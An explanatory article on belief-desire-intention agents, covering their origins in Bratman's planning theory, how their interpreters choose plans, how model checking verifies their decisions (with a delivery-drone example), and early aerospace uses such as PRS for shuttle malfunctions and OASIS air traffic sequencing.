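# Belief-desire-intention agents and the formal verification of their decisions

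## What a BDI agent is and what it means to verify its decisions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions by consulting explicit records of what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it is trying to bring about (its desires, or goals once it actively pursues them) and which courses of action it has committed to (its intentions). Engineers have written such programs to sequence aircraft arriving at an airport, diagnose faults on the space shuttle and make the high-level decisions of an unmanned aircraft. Formal verification uses mathematical and logical methods to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. For a BDI agent, the requirement concerns the agent's decisions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe a proof that whenever an unmanned aircraft's agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it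 has clearance to taxi.

To understand that sentence, a reader has to know what "believes" means in it. Engineers borrowed the vocabulary from a philosopher's theory of human planning to solve a problem with programs that have too little time to reason about what to do.

### Why a reasoner short of time makes commitments

Philosophers had commonly explained action by pairing a desire with a belief. For example, a man raises his arm because he wants a cab and believes this will get him one. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, started instead from intentions about the future and asked what part they play in practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do).

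Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons for forming such intentions in advance instead of deciding everything on the day. First, deliberation takes time, and there may be little of it when the moment to act arrives, so deciding in advance lets careful thought guide later action. Second, people have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. For example, a spouse can plan to meet the plane only if the traveller has settled on a flight.

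Bratman's own example shows how this works. He intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he must decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules the limousine out without considering its merits. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab and a bus. Bratman calls this way of using existing intentions to exclude options a "filter of admissibility".

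Wooldridge's lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* reproduce a passage in which Bratman distinguishes desires from intentions. His desire to play basketball in the afternoon is "merely a potential influencer of my conduct", because it has to compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled, and he normally stops weighing the pros and cons. A person can also have conflicting desires without being irrational, but their intentions have to be consistent with each other and with what they believe possible. People don't necessarily intend everything they expect to follow from their intentions. For example, a person can intend to go to the dentist and believe that it will hurt without intending to suffer pain.

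Commitment saves effort only if it lasts. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. She could reconsider, but that takes time and may upset other plans she has built around the evening. Bratman concludes that she may reasonably go in, even in some cases where deliberating again would have led her to choose the concert, because the benefit of switching would not have justified the time and disruption. But if she comes to believe that she cannot get in at all, she cannot rationally go on intending to.

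Not every philosopher accepts that human intentions are a separate kind of mental state. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu (2013) argues that an intention is just a desire, backed by a belief about how to satisfy it and ready to cause action without further reasoning. But he grants that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions do not consist of beliefs and desires. A BDI program has a separate store of intentions because its programmer wrote one, so its design does not depend on whether he is right about people.

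### From planning theory to program

Bratman himself took part in the first step towards software. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketched an architecture in which a filter that needs little computation discards options that clash with the agent's plans before any computationally demanding deliberation starts. An override lets through clashing options that are important enough to justify reconsidering a plan. The designer has to tune the override, because the agent spends its time reconsidering if it is too sensitive and misses changes that should have stopped it if it is not sensitive enough.

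In 1995, Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* argued for the same three stores by considering what a practical task requires. Its example is a system that assigns landing times to aircraft. The system receives wind readings from only some aircraft at some places, so it has to remember what it has learned, and these memories are its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives, which it cannot all meet together. Working out a landing sequence takes time, and the wind may shift during the calculation or while the aircraft are flying to meet their assigned times. The system therefore stores its current choice, which is its intention, and reconsiders it only when something significant happens. Rao and Georgeff chose this design over recomputing after every change, as decision theory (the mathematical theory of choosing the option with the best expected payoff) would require, and over following the first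 answer to the end, as a conventional program would.

How readily an agent should revisit its intentions is a design decision. Rao and Georgeff describe three settings:

- A blindly committed agent denies any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.
- A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops commitments accordingly.
- An open-minded agent lets changes in its desires, as well as in its beliefs, undo a commitment.

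The sequencing agent in a system then on trial at Sydney airport was single-minded, meaning that it kept its landing sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not meet its landing time. It therefore did not recalculate the sequence when the wind changed if the aircraft could still meet their times.

Some experimental evidence supports the compromise. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues describe a simulated robot that collected points on a grid where the points changed value, appeared and vanished. A "cautious" version replanned at every change, and a "bold" version replanned only at crucial moments. Even a program that never replanned collected points more efficiently than the cautious robot while the grid changed slowly, though it did much worse when the grid changed quickly. Georgeff concludes that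 a system should commit to its plans and reconsider them at crucial moments. The experiment covers only one simulated grid, so designers of other systems still have to find out which moments are crucial in theirs.

A program can have beliefs, desires and intentions in this sense without having a mind. Georgeff points out that a belief may be the value of a variable or a row in a database, a goal may be a record, and an intention may be a running thread that the system can interrupt. The terms describe the role that stored data plays in choosing an action. Logan (2013), in *Multi-Agent Programming*, defends them as useful because describing a system this way is more likely to yield insight than describing its low-level implementation. Rao and Georgeff accept that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain a separate data structure for each, but they recommend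 separate structures, partly because they expect them to simplify verification.

The BDI label also does not guarantee that an agent sticks to its intentions, so this has to be checked in the program. Martha Pollack, in her part of the paper with Georgeff, notes that a programmer can use BDI concepts and a BDI programming system while rejecting Bratman's theory of commitment.

### Model checking a three-state agent

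Model checking automatically searches all of a system's possible executions for one that violates a requirement. A simple example is a delivery drone whose agent has only three states.

| State | What the agent has stored | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising | Goal: deliver the parcel | Cruising, Warned |
| Warned | Goal: deliver the parcel. Belief: the battery is low | Returning |
| Returning | Belief: the battery is low. Intention: return to base | Returning |

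A state is a snapshot of everything relevant the program has stored. An execution is an endless path through the table, such as Cruising, Cruising, Warned, Returning, Returning and so on. Even this drone has infinitely many executions, since the warning can arrive after any number of steps or never. The checker can still cover them all by examining only three states and four transitions.

A property is a requirement in logical form. Suppose the property is that whenever the agent believes the battery is low, it eventually intends to return. The agent holds that belief only in the states Warned and Returning. Warned leads only to Returning, where the agent has the intention. The property therefore holds on every execution, and the search proves it.

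Suppose a programmer adds a rule that when a new parcel request arrives, the agent clears old alerts and takes up the new delivery. This adds a transition from Warned back to Cruising to the table. The checker finds the execution Cruising, Warned, then Cruising forever, in which the agent learns about the battery, loses the information and never turns back. This counterexample shows the programmer the exact sequence of events that causes the fault. A test flight would expose the fault only if a request arrived in the single step between the warning and the decision to return.

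The table is a model of the drone's program, so a proof about the table applies to the program only if the table represents it accurately. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using program model checking, which examines the executions of the program itself but is typically much slower.

### The operators

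To state properties, we need terms for describing time. We write an execution as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and use φ and ψ for any statements about a state.

- "Always φ", written □φ, holds at sᵢ if φ holds at sᵢ and at every later state.
- "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, holds at sᵢ if φ holds at sᵢ or at some later state.
- "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, holds at sᵢ if ψ holds at some state sⱼ, with j ≥ i, and φ holds at every state from sᵢ up to but not including sⱼ.

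Four more operators inspect the agent. Fisher and colleagues use the property language of AJPF, a model checker for BDI agents. There B p is true when p is in the agent's store of beliefs, and G p when p is among its goals. I p is true when p is a goal to which the agent has attached a list of steps to execute, and A p when the agent executes the action p. The drone's property becomes

□(B battery_low → ◇ I return)

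and a stricter one, that after a warning the agent accepts no parcel until it intends to return, becomes

□(B battery_low → (¬A accept_parcel U I return)).

A small change to a formula can introduce a mistake that makes a correct agent fail verification. The original drone has no fault, but it fails the bare requirement ◇ I return because it may cruise forever if it never receives a warning.

AJPF evaluates these operators by look-up. In Rao and Georgeff's richer logic, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and so believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Rao and Georgeff concede that the proof procedures for such an agent are not computable, and their practical system stores only simple facts about the current state of the world.

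The position of the "not" also matters. ¬B battery_low is true when the store has no entry that the battery is low, while B ¬battery_low is true only when the store has an entry that it is not low. Dennis and colleagues propose replacing the requirement □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, with □B ¬bad, which they paraphrase as the agent never believing that something bad happens. On the look-up reading, the paraphrase is weaker than the formula, because an agent with no beliefs would satisfy the paraphrase but violate the formula. A reader judging a proof should therefore rely on the formula rather than the paraphrase.

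### Readable, verified and safe

People can easily confuse three claims about a BDI agent: that a person can read its program, that its choices provably satisfy a property, and that the whole machine is safe.

An agent's program is readable if a person can tell from it why the agent acted as it did. For Fisher and colleagues, this distinguishes a "rational agent", which has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to explain them, from neural networks and complex control systems, whose reasons are often opaque. Such explanations are useful, especially after an accident, but a reader takes in only a few rules at a time, and faults often lie in how rules combine. The drone's rule about new parcels, for example, is easy to read on its own. Fisher and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a satellite agent when an attempted proof failed. If a message asked the satellite to change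 position while it was recovering from a broken fuel line, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to move to two places at once.

Verifying an agent's choices means using a checker to show that every execution it considers satisfies a stated property. The result covers only that property and those executions, and if the property contains a B, it concerns what the agent has stored as a belief, whether or not that belief is true. For example, a drone with a stuck battery gauge never comes to believe that its battery is low, so it satisfies □(B battery_low → ◇ I return) even when it runs out of power and crashes. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that whenever their search-and-rescue robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty, but the robot may still leave behind a survivor whom its sensors missed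 under the rubble.

They defend the restriction on two grounds. First, nobody can model the real world exactly, so a proof about outcomes would rest on assumptions that are hard to see. Second, people already judge human operators this way. An aircraft safety case usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. With an agent, an analyst can examine the intentions directly and tell whether it chose a dangerous action knowingly or by accident. This is a good argument for carrying out the proof, but the proof still covers only the agent's decisions and not the aircraft's behaviour.

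For the whole machine to be safe, the agent's beliefs must also be accurate enough, the control systems must carry out what the agent decides, and the hardware must work. Fisher and colleagues leave the control systems to mathematical analysis and simulation, and the hardware to tests in real environments. They leave the accuracy of beliefs to a separate analysis, which they did not attempt.

The agent's abilities matter as much as the strength of the claim. A proof about three states is little help to someone who must certify a drone that has hundreds of rules or that learns. In the introduction to their paper, Georgeff and colleagues note the complaint that the basic BDI model is poorly suited to learning systems, though Pollack replies that she sees nothing in Bratman's theory that rules out learning. Fisher and colleagues had not considered learning, or agents that devise new plans, in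 any detail. Judging a published result therefore requires knowing how much the agent could do, as well as whether the result shows that the agent is readable, that its choices are verified or that the machine is safe.

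## How a BDI program chooses what to do

A programmer writes a BDI agent mainly as a library of plans. While the agent runs, an interpreter selects which plan to use and which step to execute next. Two agents with the same plans can behave differently under different interpreters, so a proof about an agent's choices depends on the interpreter as well as the plans.

Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, writes a plan as

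trigger : {guard} ← body

The trigger is an event: the agent gains a belief (+b), loses one (−b) or takes on a goal (+!g). The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals. The body lists the steps, which can be actions, changes to the beliefs, or further goals that need plans of their own (subgoals). Plans can also contain variables. In one of Dennis's examples, a robot's plan for reaching a room is

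+!goto(Room) : {upstairs(Room)} ← +!goto(stairs); +!goto(Room)

If the robot takes on the goal goto(room1) and believes that room1 is upstairs, the interpreter substitutes room1 for Room. The robot then goes to the stairs before it looks for a way to the room.

### The reasoning cycle

The interpreter repeats a loop, the reasoning cycle. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, write such a loop out as algorithms. Leaving aside the features that they add to it, one turn runs as follows:

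1. The agent collects its percepts. It adds new ones to its beliefs and deletes beliefs that its sensors no longer report.
2. Each addition or deletion creates an event, which joins any events still waiting from earlier cycles.
3. The interpreter takes one waiting event.
4. It finds the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event.
5. It checks their guards and keeps the plans whose guards are true. These are the applicable plans.
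6. It selects one applicable plan.
7. The body of that plan joins an intention. If the event came from outside, the body starts a new intention. If the event was a subgoal of an existing intention, the body goes on top of that intention, and the agent has to finish it before continuing with the steps underneath.
8. The interpreter picks one intention and executes its next step.

An event marks a change, so a belief that stays true triggers nothing. The interpreter checks a plan's guard when it selects the plan, but does not check it again before each step.

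### A drone with five plans

Suppose the delivery drone from the previous section has these plans:

| Plan | Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +!deliver | true | fly_leg_1; fly_leg_2; release_parcel |
| 2 | +battery_low | true | +!return |
| 3 | +!return | B calm | fly_direct; land |
| 4 | +!return | true | fly_sheltered; land |
| 5 | +request | ¬B battery_low | accept_parcel |

The drone believes that the wind is calm. It has the goal deliver and has selected plan 1, but has not yet flown the first leg. Then, in the same cycle, its sensors report a low battery and a customer requests another delivery. In this example, the interpreter handles the oldest event first (with the battery warning ahead of the request), chooses the plan listed first, and executes the newest intention that has a step ready.

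| Cycle | Event handled | Step executed | Beliefs afterwards | Goals afterwards | Intentions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +battery_low: plan 2 starts a new intention | +!return | calm, battery_low, request | deliver, return | Delivery: fly_leg_1, fly_leg_2, release_parcel. Battery: return, with no plan yet |
| 2 | +request: plan 5 is relevant but its guard is false, so nothing happens | fly_leg_1 | calm, battery_low, request | deliver, return | Delivery: fly_leg_2, release_parcel. Battery: return, with no plan yet |
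| 3 | +!return: plans 3 and 4 both apply, and the interpreter takes plan 3 | fly_direct | calm, battery_low, request | deliver, return | Delivery: fly_leg_2, release_parcel. Battery: land |
| 4 | None | land | calm, battery_low, request | deliver | Delivery: fly_leg_2, release_parcel |
| 5 | None | fly_leg_2 | calm, battery_low, request | deliver | Delivery: release_parcel |

The drone refuses the new parcel, as the programmer wanted, but it makes two mistakes. In cycle 2 it flies a leg of the old delivery although it already has the goal of returning. The interpreter handled the request as that cycle's event, so the goal had no plan yet and the delivery was the only intention with a step ready. In cycle 5 the drone takes off from base with a low battery. Plan 2 gave it a new goal without removing the old one, and the belief battery_low has not changed since cycle 1, so no new event triggers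 a return.

The property □(B battery_low → ◇ I return) from the previous section exposes the second mistake, because after cycle 4 the drone still believes that its battery is low but never again intends to return. A repaired drone that waited at base to be charged would also violate the formula, so the programmer would have to add an exception for being at base. The programmer could fix the program by turning each leg into a subgoal whose plan has the guard ¬B battery_low. The interpreter would then check the battery before each leg, which would fix both mistakes.

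The result also depends on when percepts become beliefs. In the loop above, the agent adds both beliefs before the interpreter checks any plan. In standard Gwendolen, each new percept instead creates an intention to add a belief, and the agent executes that intention in a later cycle. The drone could then add the belief about the request, find plan 5 applicable and accept the parcel before adding the belief about the low battery. Dennis notes that EASS, a variant of the language, updates beliefs immediately. The same five plans could therefore satisfy "never accept a parcel after a battery warning" in EASS but violate it in standard Gwendolen.

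### From PRS to Gwendolen

The design goes back to the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Lansky described in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987). Most planning programs of the time worked out a complete sequence of actions before acting. Georgeff and Lansky objected that an agent often learns what it needs to know while acting. For example, a driver going to the airport finds out during the drive which lane to take and when to slow down. Searching for a complete plan can also take too long when the situation keeps changing.

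PRS stores procedures that people have already worked out, which its designers called knowledge areas and later languages call plans. The body of a knowledge area is a network of subgoals, with branches and loops, and the system looks for a way to achieve a subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal. PRS also has a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a stack of the procedures under way (the intentions) and an interpreter. Georgeff and Lansky used it to control a robot called Flakey in a space-station scenario. In the scenario, the robot notices a malfunction light while fetching a wrench, interrupts the errand to deal with the fault and then resumes it.

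PRS also has metalevel plans, which concern the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. A metalevel plan can, for example, choose between several applicable plans or reorder the intentions. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, explain that the interpreter has a fast default for every decision, which a metalevel plan can override when the programmer has supplied better knowledge. Agents that frequently invoke metalevel plans are cautious and spend more time deciding than bold agents, which rarely invoke them.

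Georgeff and Ingrand could guarantee how quickly PRS notices an event. Let p be the longest time that any basic action takes, n the largest number of events that can arrive per second, and t the longest time that the interpreter needs to find the applicable plans for one event. If a cycle lasts R seconds, up to nR events arrive during it, and finding plans for them takes up to nRt seconds. The longest possible cycle therefore satisfies R = p + nRt, so

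R = p / (1 − nt), provided that nt < 1.

For example, if actions take at most 0.1 seconds, ten events arrive per second and each takes 0.05 seconds to process, the agent notices every event within 0.2 seconds. If nt, the number of events per second multiplied by the seconds needed to process each one, reaches 1, the agent may fall behind. The guarantee covers noticing an event but not responding to it, since the agent may still have to decide what to do. It also requires the interpreter to select plans by simple pattern matching. In Gwendolen, checking a guard can involve inference from stored rules, which can take much longer, so a Gwendolen programmer would need to show separately that every guard check finishes in time.

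Later systems kept the basic design but changed the details, which matters for proofs about them. A proof about a program needs a formal semantics, a mathematical account of what each step does to the agent's state. PRS influenced many systems before anyone had written a complete semantics for it. d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues (2004) report that, as a result, systems that claimed to follow PRS differed from it in important ways. The 2004 paper specifies an idealised version of dMARS, the successor to PRS, and extends work begun in *A Formal Specification of dMARS* (d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues, 1998).

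| System | What it changed | Published formal semantics |
|---|---|---|
| PRS (1987) | Expanded stored procedures while acting, and added metalevel plans | None complete when its successor dMARS appeared |
| dMARS | Rebuilt PRS in C++ for large distributed systems | Yes, for an idealised version |
| AgentSpeak(L) (Rao, 1996) | Reduced the PRS design to a small logic-based language | Yes |
| Jason | Made an extended AgentSpeak run in practice, with communication between agents and beliefs that follow perception | Yes, for the AgentSpeak core |
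| JACK | Added BDI constructs to Java for commercial use | No complete one appears to exist |
| GOAL | Described goals as states to reach, and chose actions by rules over beliefs and goals | Yes |
| Gwendolen (2008) | Designed for model checking from the start | Yes, revised in 2017 |

Dennis and Farwer created the Gwendolen language partly to test a toolkit for building BDI interpreters and the toolkit's connection to a model checker. Gwendolen's semantics consists of rules that define which state can follow which. For example, under one rule, if the next step is to add a belief b, the following state has b in the belief base and a new intention that records the change as an event. The rules divide the reasoning cycle into six stages, in which the agent selects an intention, finds applicable plans, applies one, executes a step, perceives, and finally processes its messages. An agent with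 nothing to do goes straight to the perception stage.

Dennis published the 2017 rules because Gwendolen had changed several times since 2008, so a proof about a Gwendolen program should specify the version of the language. The version also matters for GOAL. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) explains how to run and model check GOAL programs with the same toolkit, and has a chapter on how the toolkit's GOAL differs from the one in the language's own guide. A proof obtained with the toolkit applies to the original language only where the two agree.

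### How the programmer's choices affect a proof

When several plans apply, Gwendolen by default takes the one listed first, though an application can substitute its own method. The order of the plans therefore affects what the agent does. If the programmer listed the drone's plan 4 before plan 3, the drone would always take the sheltered route, and a proof that it flies directly in calm wind would no longer hold. AgentSpeak leaves the method of selection to the implementer. A checker can allow for any method by exploring every applicable plan at every choice. The search takes longer, but the proof still holds if the interpreter's method later changes. If the agent uses metalevel plans, they also affect the choice, so the proof has to cover them too.

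The order in which the agent pursues its intentions matters just as much. By default, Gwendolen takes the newest intention that is not suspended, and PRS also puts new intentions first. This suits emergencies, but an older intention may never finish if new events keep arriving. A proof that the drone eventually delivers its parcel would therefore need an assumption about how often events arrive. If the interpreter gave every intention a turn, the proof would not need that assumption, but the steps of different intentions would be mixed, and the number of possible orders grows quickly.

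A Gwendolen programmer can prevent this mixing by locking an intention, so that the agent executes nothing else until the intention reaches an unlock step. A lock is useful when several beliefs have to change together, because no other plan can act on a half-finished update. However, standard Gwendolen adds percepts to the beliefs through separate intentions, so a drone that locks its landing sequence cannot come to believe that its battery is low until the sequence ends. Until then, a property about how the drone responds to that belief does not constrain the drone, as with the stuck gauge in the previous section. An intention can also suspend itself until the agent acquires a particular belief. If the agent never acquires it, the intention never resumes, so a proof that the intention finishes needs an assumption about the percepts.

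PRS also differs from Gwendolen in how it handles failure. When an attempt to achieve a goal fails, PRS tries each of the other applicable plans once and then gives up, unless a metalevel plan intervenes. Georgeff and Ingrand chose this limit because an agent seldom knows enough about the world to tell whether a second attempt would work, and without a limit it could keep trying forever. The limit makes it easier to prove that the agent eventually achieves or abandons a goal, but the agent may abandon one that a second attempt would have achieved.

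In Gwendolen, the response to a failed action depends on what triggered the plan:

- If the trigger was a goal, the agent marks the goal as a problem, and the programmer can write a plan for dealing with it. Without such a plan, Dennis's rules leave the failed action in place and the agent tries it again.
- If the trigger was a belief, the agent skips the failed action and moves on to the next step.

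The drone would therefore keep retrying fly_direct, which belongs to a plan for a goal, but would ignore a failed accept_parcel. To prove that the drone eventually lands, someone would have to assume that fly_direct eventually succeeds, or write and verify a recovery plan.

Programmers also have to decide when a goal ends. Gwendolen has two kinds of goal. A perform goal ends once the agent has carried out a plan for it, whatever the result. An achieve goal ends when the agent believes that it is true, and if the plan finishes without bringing this about, the agent plans for it again. Suppose a drone has to be at base before it opens its cargo door. If being at base is an achieve goal, the semantics guarantees that the drone believed it was at base before it went on to open the door. If it is a perform goal, the drone goes on to open the door even if it landed somewhere else. An agent may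 pursue an achieve goal forever, so proving that the goal ends requires assuming that it is attainable.

An agent that is single-minded in the sense of the previous section should also give up goals that it can no longer achieve. The loop that Rao and Georgeff proposed in 1995 drops achieved and impossible goals at the end of every cycle. Gwendolen leaves it to the programmer to drop impossible goals, and its rule for dropping a goal searches only the intention that the agent is executing. A programmer might try to repair the drone by adding "drop the goal deliver" to the start of plan 2, but the delivery is in a different intention, so the rule would not find it. No other published rule applies to that step, so the step would stay at the front of the battery intention and the drone would never adopt the goal of returning. A model checker that followed the published rules would report this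 failure.

### Reactions inside goals, and plans from logic

In a 2026 paper that expands a 2020 abstract, Bordini and colleagues trace problems like the drone's to the way programmers write reactions. An event triggers plan 2, for example, but the plan includes no goal that explains the reaction. Only the programmer knows the reason for it, and the agent cannot connect the reaction to the task it affects.

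In their model, every plan in the library belongs to a goal and can contain subplans and reactive rules. A rule inside a plan is active only while the agent pursues that goal. Each plan can also have a goal condition, which the interpreter tests at the start of every cycle. If the condition is true, the agent drops the plan and any subplans it started for it. Gwendolen tests an achieve goal only when it reaches the step that adopts the goal, so it may finish a plan whose purpose someone else has already achieved.

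If the drone's reaction to a low battery were part of its delivery plan, the steps for returning would go before the remaining delivery steps. The drone could not then fly another leg before returning, which removes the mistake in cycle 2. It would still resume the delivery after landing unless the programmer handled that separately. A proof would also have to cover two new problems. A drone with no active goal would not react to the battery at all, so Bordini and colleagues recommend making battery charge a goal that the agent maintains. Because the interpreter passes each event to every intention, a drone with two deliveries could also start two returns.

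Bordini and colleagues added the model to Jason and to ASTRA, another AgentSpeak language. They tested it on a protocol in which one agent asks eleven others for bids and awards a contract. Running time grew in proportion to the number of contracts, and both extended languages were faster than the originals. The Jason agent, for example, no longer wasted time considering plans for handling bids before it had finished asking for them. Bordini and colleagues accept that the speed advantage may be specific to this application, and they consider the clearer programs a more important benefit. They did not verify any of the programs, so whether the model makes proofs easier remains untested.

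Another approach is to generate the plans automatically. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, argues that writing AgentSpeak plans by hand is tedious and error-prone. ATL is a logic for stating what a group of agents can achieve no matter what the other agents do. Léveillé's tool takes a model of the environment and a goal written in ATL, and uses a model checker to find a strategy that achieves the goal. It repeats this for every combination of facts the agents may be uncertain about, then turns the strategies into plans. Generating the plans in advance avoids running a computationally demanding check while the agents are acting.

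Léveillé tried the tool on a game in which two agents start at random positions on a grid and have to mine a treasure together. The generated plans led them to it. But the method treats a goal as attainable even when the right action depends on something the agent cannot observe, so a generated plan may contain the wrong action for the agent's situation. The strategies also depend on how accurately the environment is modeled. While the plans run, the interpreter still decides how to interleave them and what to do when an action fails, so a proof about the agent's decisions still requires verifying the finished program.

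## What BDI agents have done in aerospace and defence

Engineers began to build BDI agents for aerospace in the 1980s, about twenty years before the introduction of Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for model checking. Their agents worked through shuttle malfunction procedures, sequenced airport arrivals from live radar data and played fighter pilots in simulations. The engineers relied on simulated faults, trials and human supervision to catch bad decisions. Accounts of this work often do not clearly distinguish tests from operational service, so readers need to know which stage each system reached to judge the record.

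### A shuttle malfunction, step by step

The space shuttle's reaction control system turned the vehicle using small thrusters in three modules, one at the front and two at the rear. In each module, helium pushed fuel and oxidiser out of their tanks. Regulators reduced the helium's pressure from about 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 245 psi before it reached the propellant. Two helium lines, A and B, supplied each propellant tank, so the crew could switch lines if one failed. Astronauts dealt with faults by following written procedures, and at least four mission controllers watched the thrusters throughout a normal flight.

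In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand describe how they turned these procedures into plans for PRS and divided the work between two agents. The procedures agent held the malfunction procedures much as they appear in the shuttle's manuals, and it reasoned only about pressures and valve positions. The interface agent worked out those pressures and positions from sensors and indicators, and prompted the astronauts to move switches. A simulator built for the project supplied the readings and could imitate leaks, stuck valves, failed regulators and faulty sensors.

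Suppose that the regulator on line A of a fuel tank fails and lets through too much helium. The two agents respond as follows:

1. The pressure rises above 300 psi and sets off an alarm. The alarm triggers a plan in the procedures agent, which asks the interface agent for the current pressure.
2. The high readings have also triggered plans in the interface agent that check for faulty sensors. If it is still checking when the request arrives, it finishes before it answers. It then reports that the pressure really is above 300 psi.
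3. The procedures agent now believes that the tank is overpressurised. This belief triggers a plan with the subgoals of closing the valves on both lines. Valve B is already closed, so the agent has nothing to do for that subgoal. For valve A, it sends a request to the interface agent.
4. The interface agent asks an astronaut to move the switch, then watches an indicator that shows the valve's actual position. The valve takes about two seconds to move. During that time the indicator disagrees with the switch and briefly shows a striped pattern, either of which could also mean a fault. Each sign starts its own intention, which waits to see whether the problem clears. If the stripes are still there after ten seconds, the agent warns the crew.
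5. The procedures agent concludes that regulator A has failed and requests the opening of valve B.
6. The crew should then hand valve B over to the flight computers, but the computers would shut it again while the pressure was above 300 psi. The procedures agent therefore asks the interface agent to report when the pressure has dropped, and suspends this intention while it does other work. When the report arrives, it resumes the intention and asks for the switch to go to computer control.

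The agents diagnosed the problem and decided what to do next, and astronauts moved the switches. The expertise came from procedures that people had already written. PRS added the ability to follow several procedures at once and to suspend one without losing its place.

This ability also created a hazard, which Georgeff and Ingrand illustrate with a faulty sensor. One of the two pressure sensors on an oxidiser tank jams at 170 psi while the other correctly reads 245. The low reading sets off an alarm, and the procedures agent requests the pressure. If the interface agent answered before checking its sensors, it would average the two readings and report 207 psi. They therefore labelled certain plans as "safety handlers" and wrote a metalevel plan that runs them before everything else. With this priority, the interface agent finds the jammed sensor first and reports 245 psi, and the procedures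 agent dismisses the alarm.

The agent could give a wrong answer even if its plans for answering requests and checking sensors were both correct, because it could run them in the wrong order. A model checker is well suited to finding this kind of fault, since it could search for any execution in which the agent reports a pressure before it has finished checking the sensor. Georgeff and Ingrand had only their priority scheme and simulated runs.

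A second weakness would remain however the plans were ordered. When two sensors disagree, the interface agent waits a few seconds in case the mismatch clears. If one reading is then outside the normal range, the agent assumes that sensor is broken. Astronauts and mission controllers used the same rule. But suppose the tank has leaked down to 170 psi and the other sensor has jammed at 245. The agent discards the correct reading and reports a normal pressure. Other sensors might still reveal the leak, but a proof about the agent's choices would not, just as it would not reveal the drone's stuck battery gauge.

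### The size of the shuttle program, and whether it flew

Georgeff and Ingrand's 1989 paper gives the size of the shuttle program as over 100 plans and 1,000 facts, and encyclopedia accounts also report over 1,000 facts. This number overstates the difficulty of the agent's task, because PRS also stored permanent facts, such as how the parts of a subsystem fit together. Only facts that can change add to the number of states that a model checker would have to search.

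Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, timed PRS on three faults: a failed pressure sensor, a failed regulator and a leak. The whole set took about six minutes on a Sun workstation, which could have run it three times faster than real time. Each agent noticed new events in less than a second. Total response times were harder to interpret because many procedures wait for a pressure to fall or for an astronaut to flip a switch. They also report that, in the experience of mission controllers, PRS carried out procedures much faster than a person could, but they give no timings for people to support this.

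The developers' papers do not support the claim in some encyclopedia accounts that a version of PRS monitored the thrusters on the shuttle Discovery. The developers' 1989 paper reports results from a simulator. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems*, Georgeff and Ingrand call their experiments "a severe and positive test", but they also write that critical research problems remained before the system would be reliable enough for actual space operations. They planned to test it next on the main shuttle simulators at NASA's Johnson Space Center, and in 1990 they wrote that it was being tested there. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 list of applications of PRS and its successor includes shuttle diagnosis but does not mention a flight.

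NASA's later publication *A Match Made in Space* (2006) may have encouraged the stronger claim. Its abstract says the agency turned to artificial intelligence to keep the thrusters from malfunctioning "during space shuttle flights", but this describes a purpose, and the abstract names no mission. Someone may later have run PRS on the ground with data from Discovery, which would have been a more demanding test than a simulator, but PRS would not have controlled anything. On the developers' own evidence, PRS was a prototype that reached testing at the Johnson Space Center, and its use during a flight is unconfirmed.

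### Sequencing aircraft at Sydney

Rao and Georgeff illustrated their theory with OASIS, an air traffic system that worked with live data. It estimated when each arriving aircraft would land, put the aircraft in order, assigned new landing times and checked whether each aircraft was keeping to its time. Every arriving aircraft had its own agent. Other agents served the whole airport, including one each to choose the sequence, model the wind and check trajectories. Up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once.

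The aircraft agents in OASIS worked out trajectories, while pilots flew the aircraft. Rao and Georgeff's description of the agents as "responsible for flying the aircraft" could therefore mislead a reader. OASIS gave its directives to flow controllers, the staff who manage the stream of arrivals, so a person would have had to act on a bad directive before it affected an aircraft.

The implemented agents also decided less than the theory suggests. In the theoretical account, an aircraft agent considers a separate possible world for each wind speed it might meet. It then keeps the trajectories that arrive at the assigned time and picks the best of them by criteria such as fuel consumption. The program stored only its current belief about the wind. Its programmers had already chosen to prioritise fuel efficiency, so its plans left out other trajectories that might also have arrived on time,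 such as flying low at full speed. These simplifications were sensible because they saved time while the system was running, but a proof about the theoretical agent would not automatically apply to the program.

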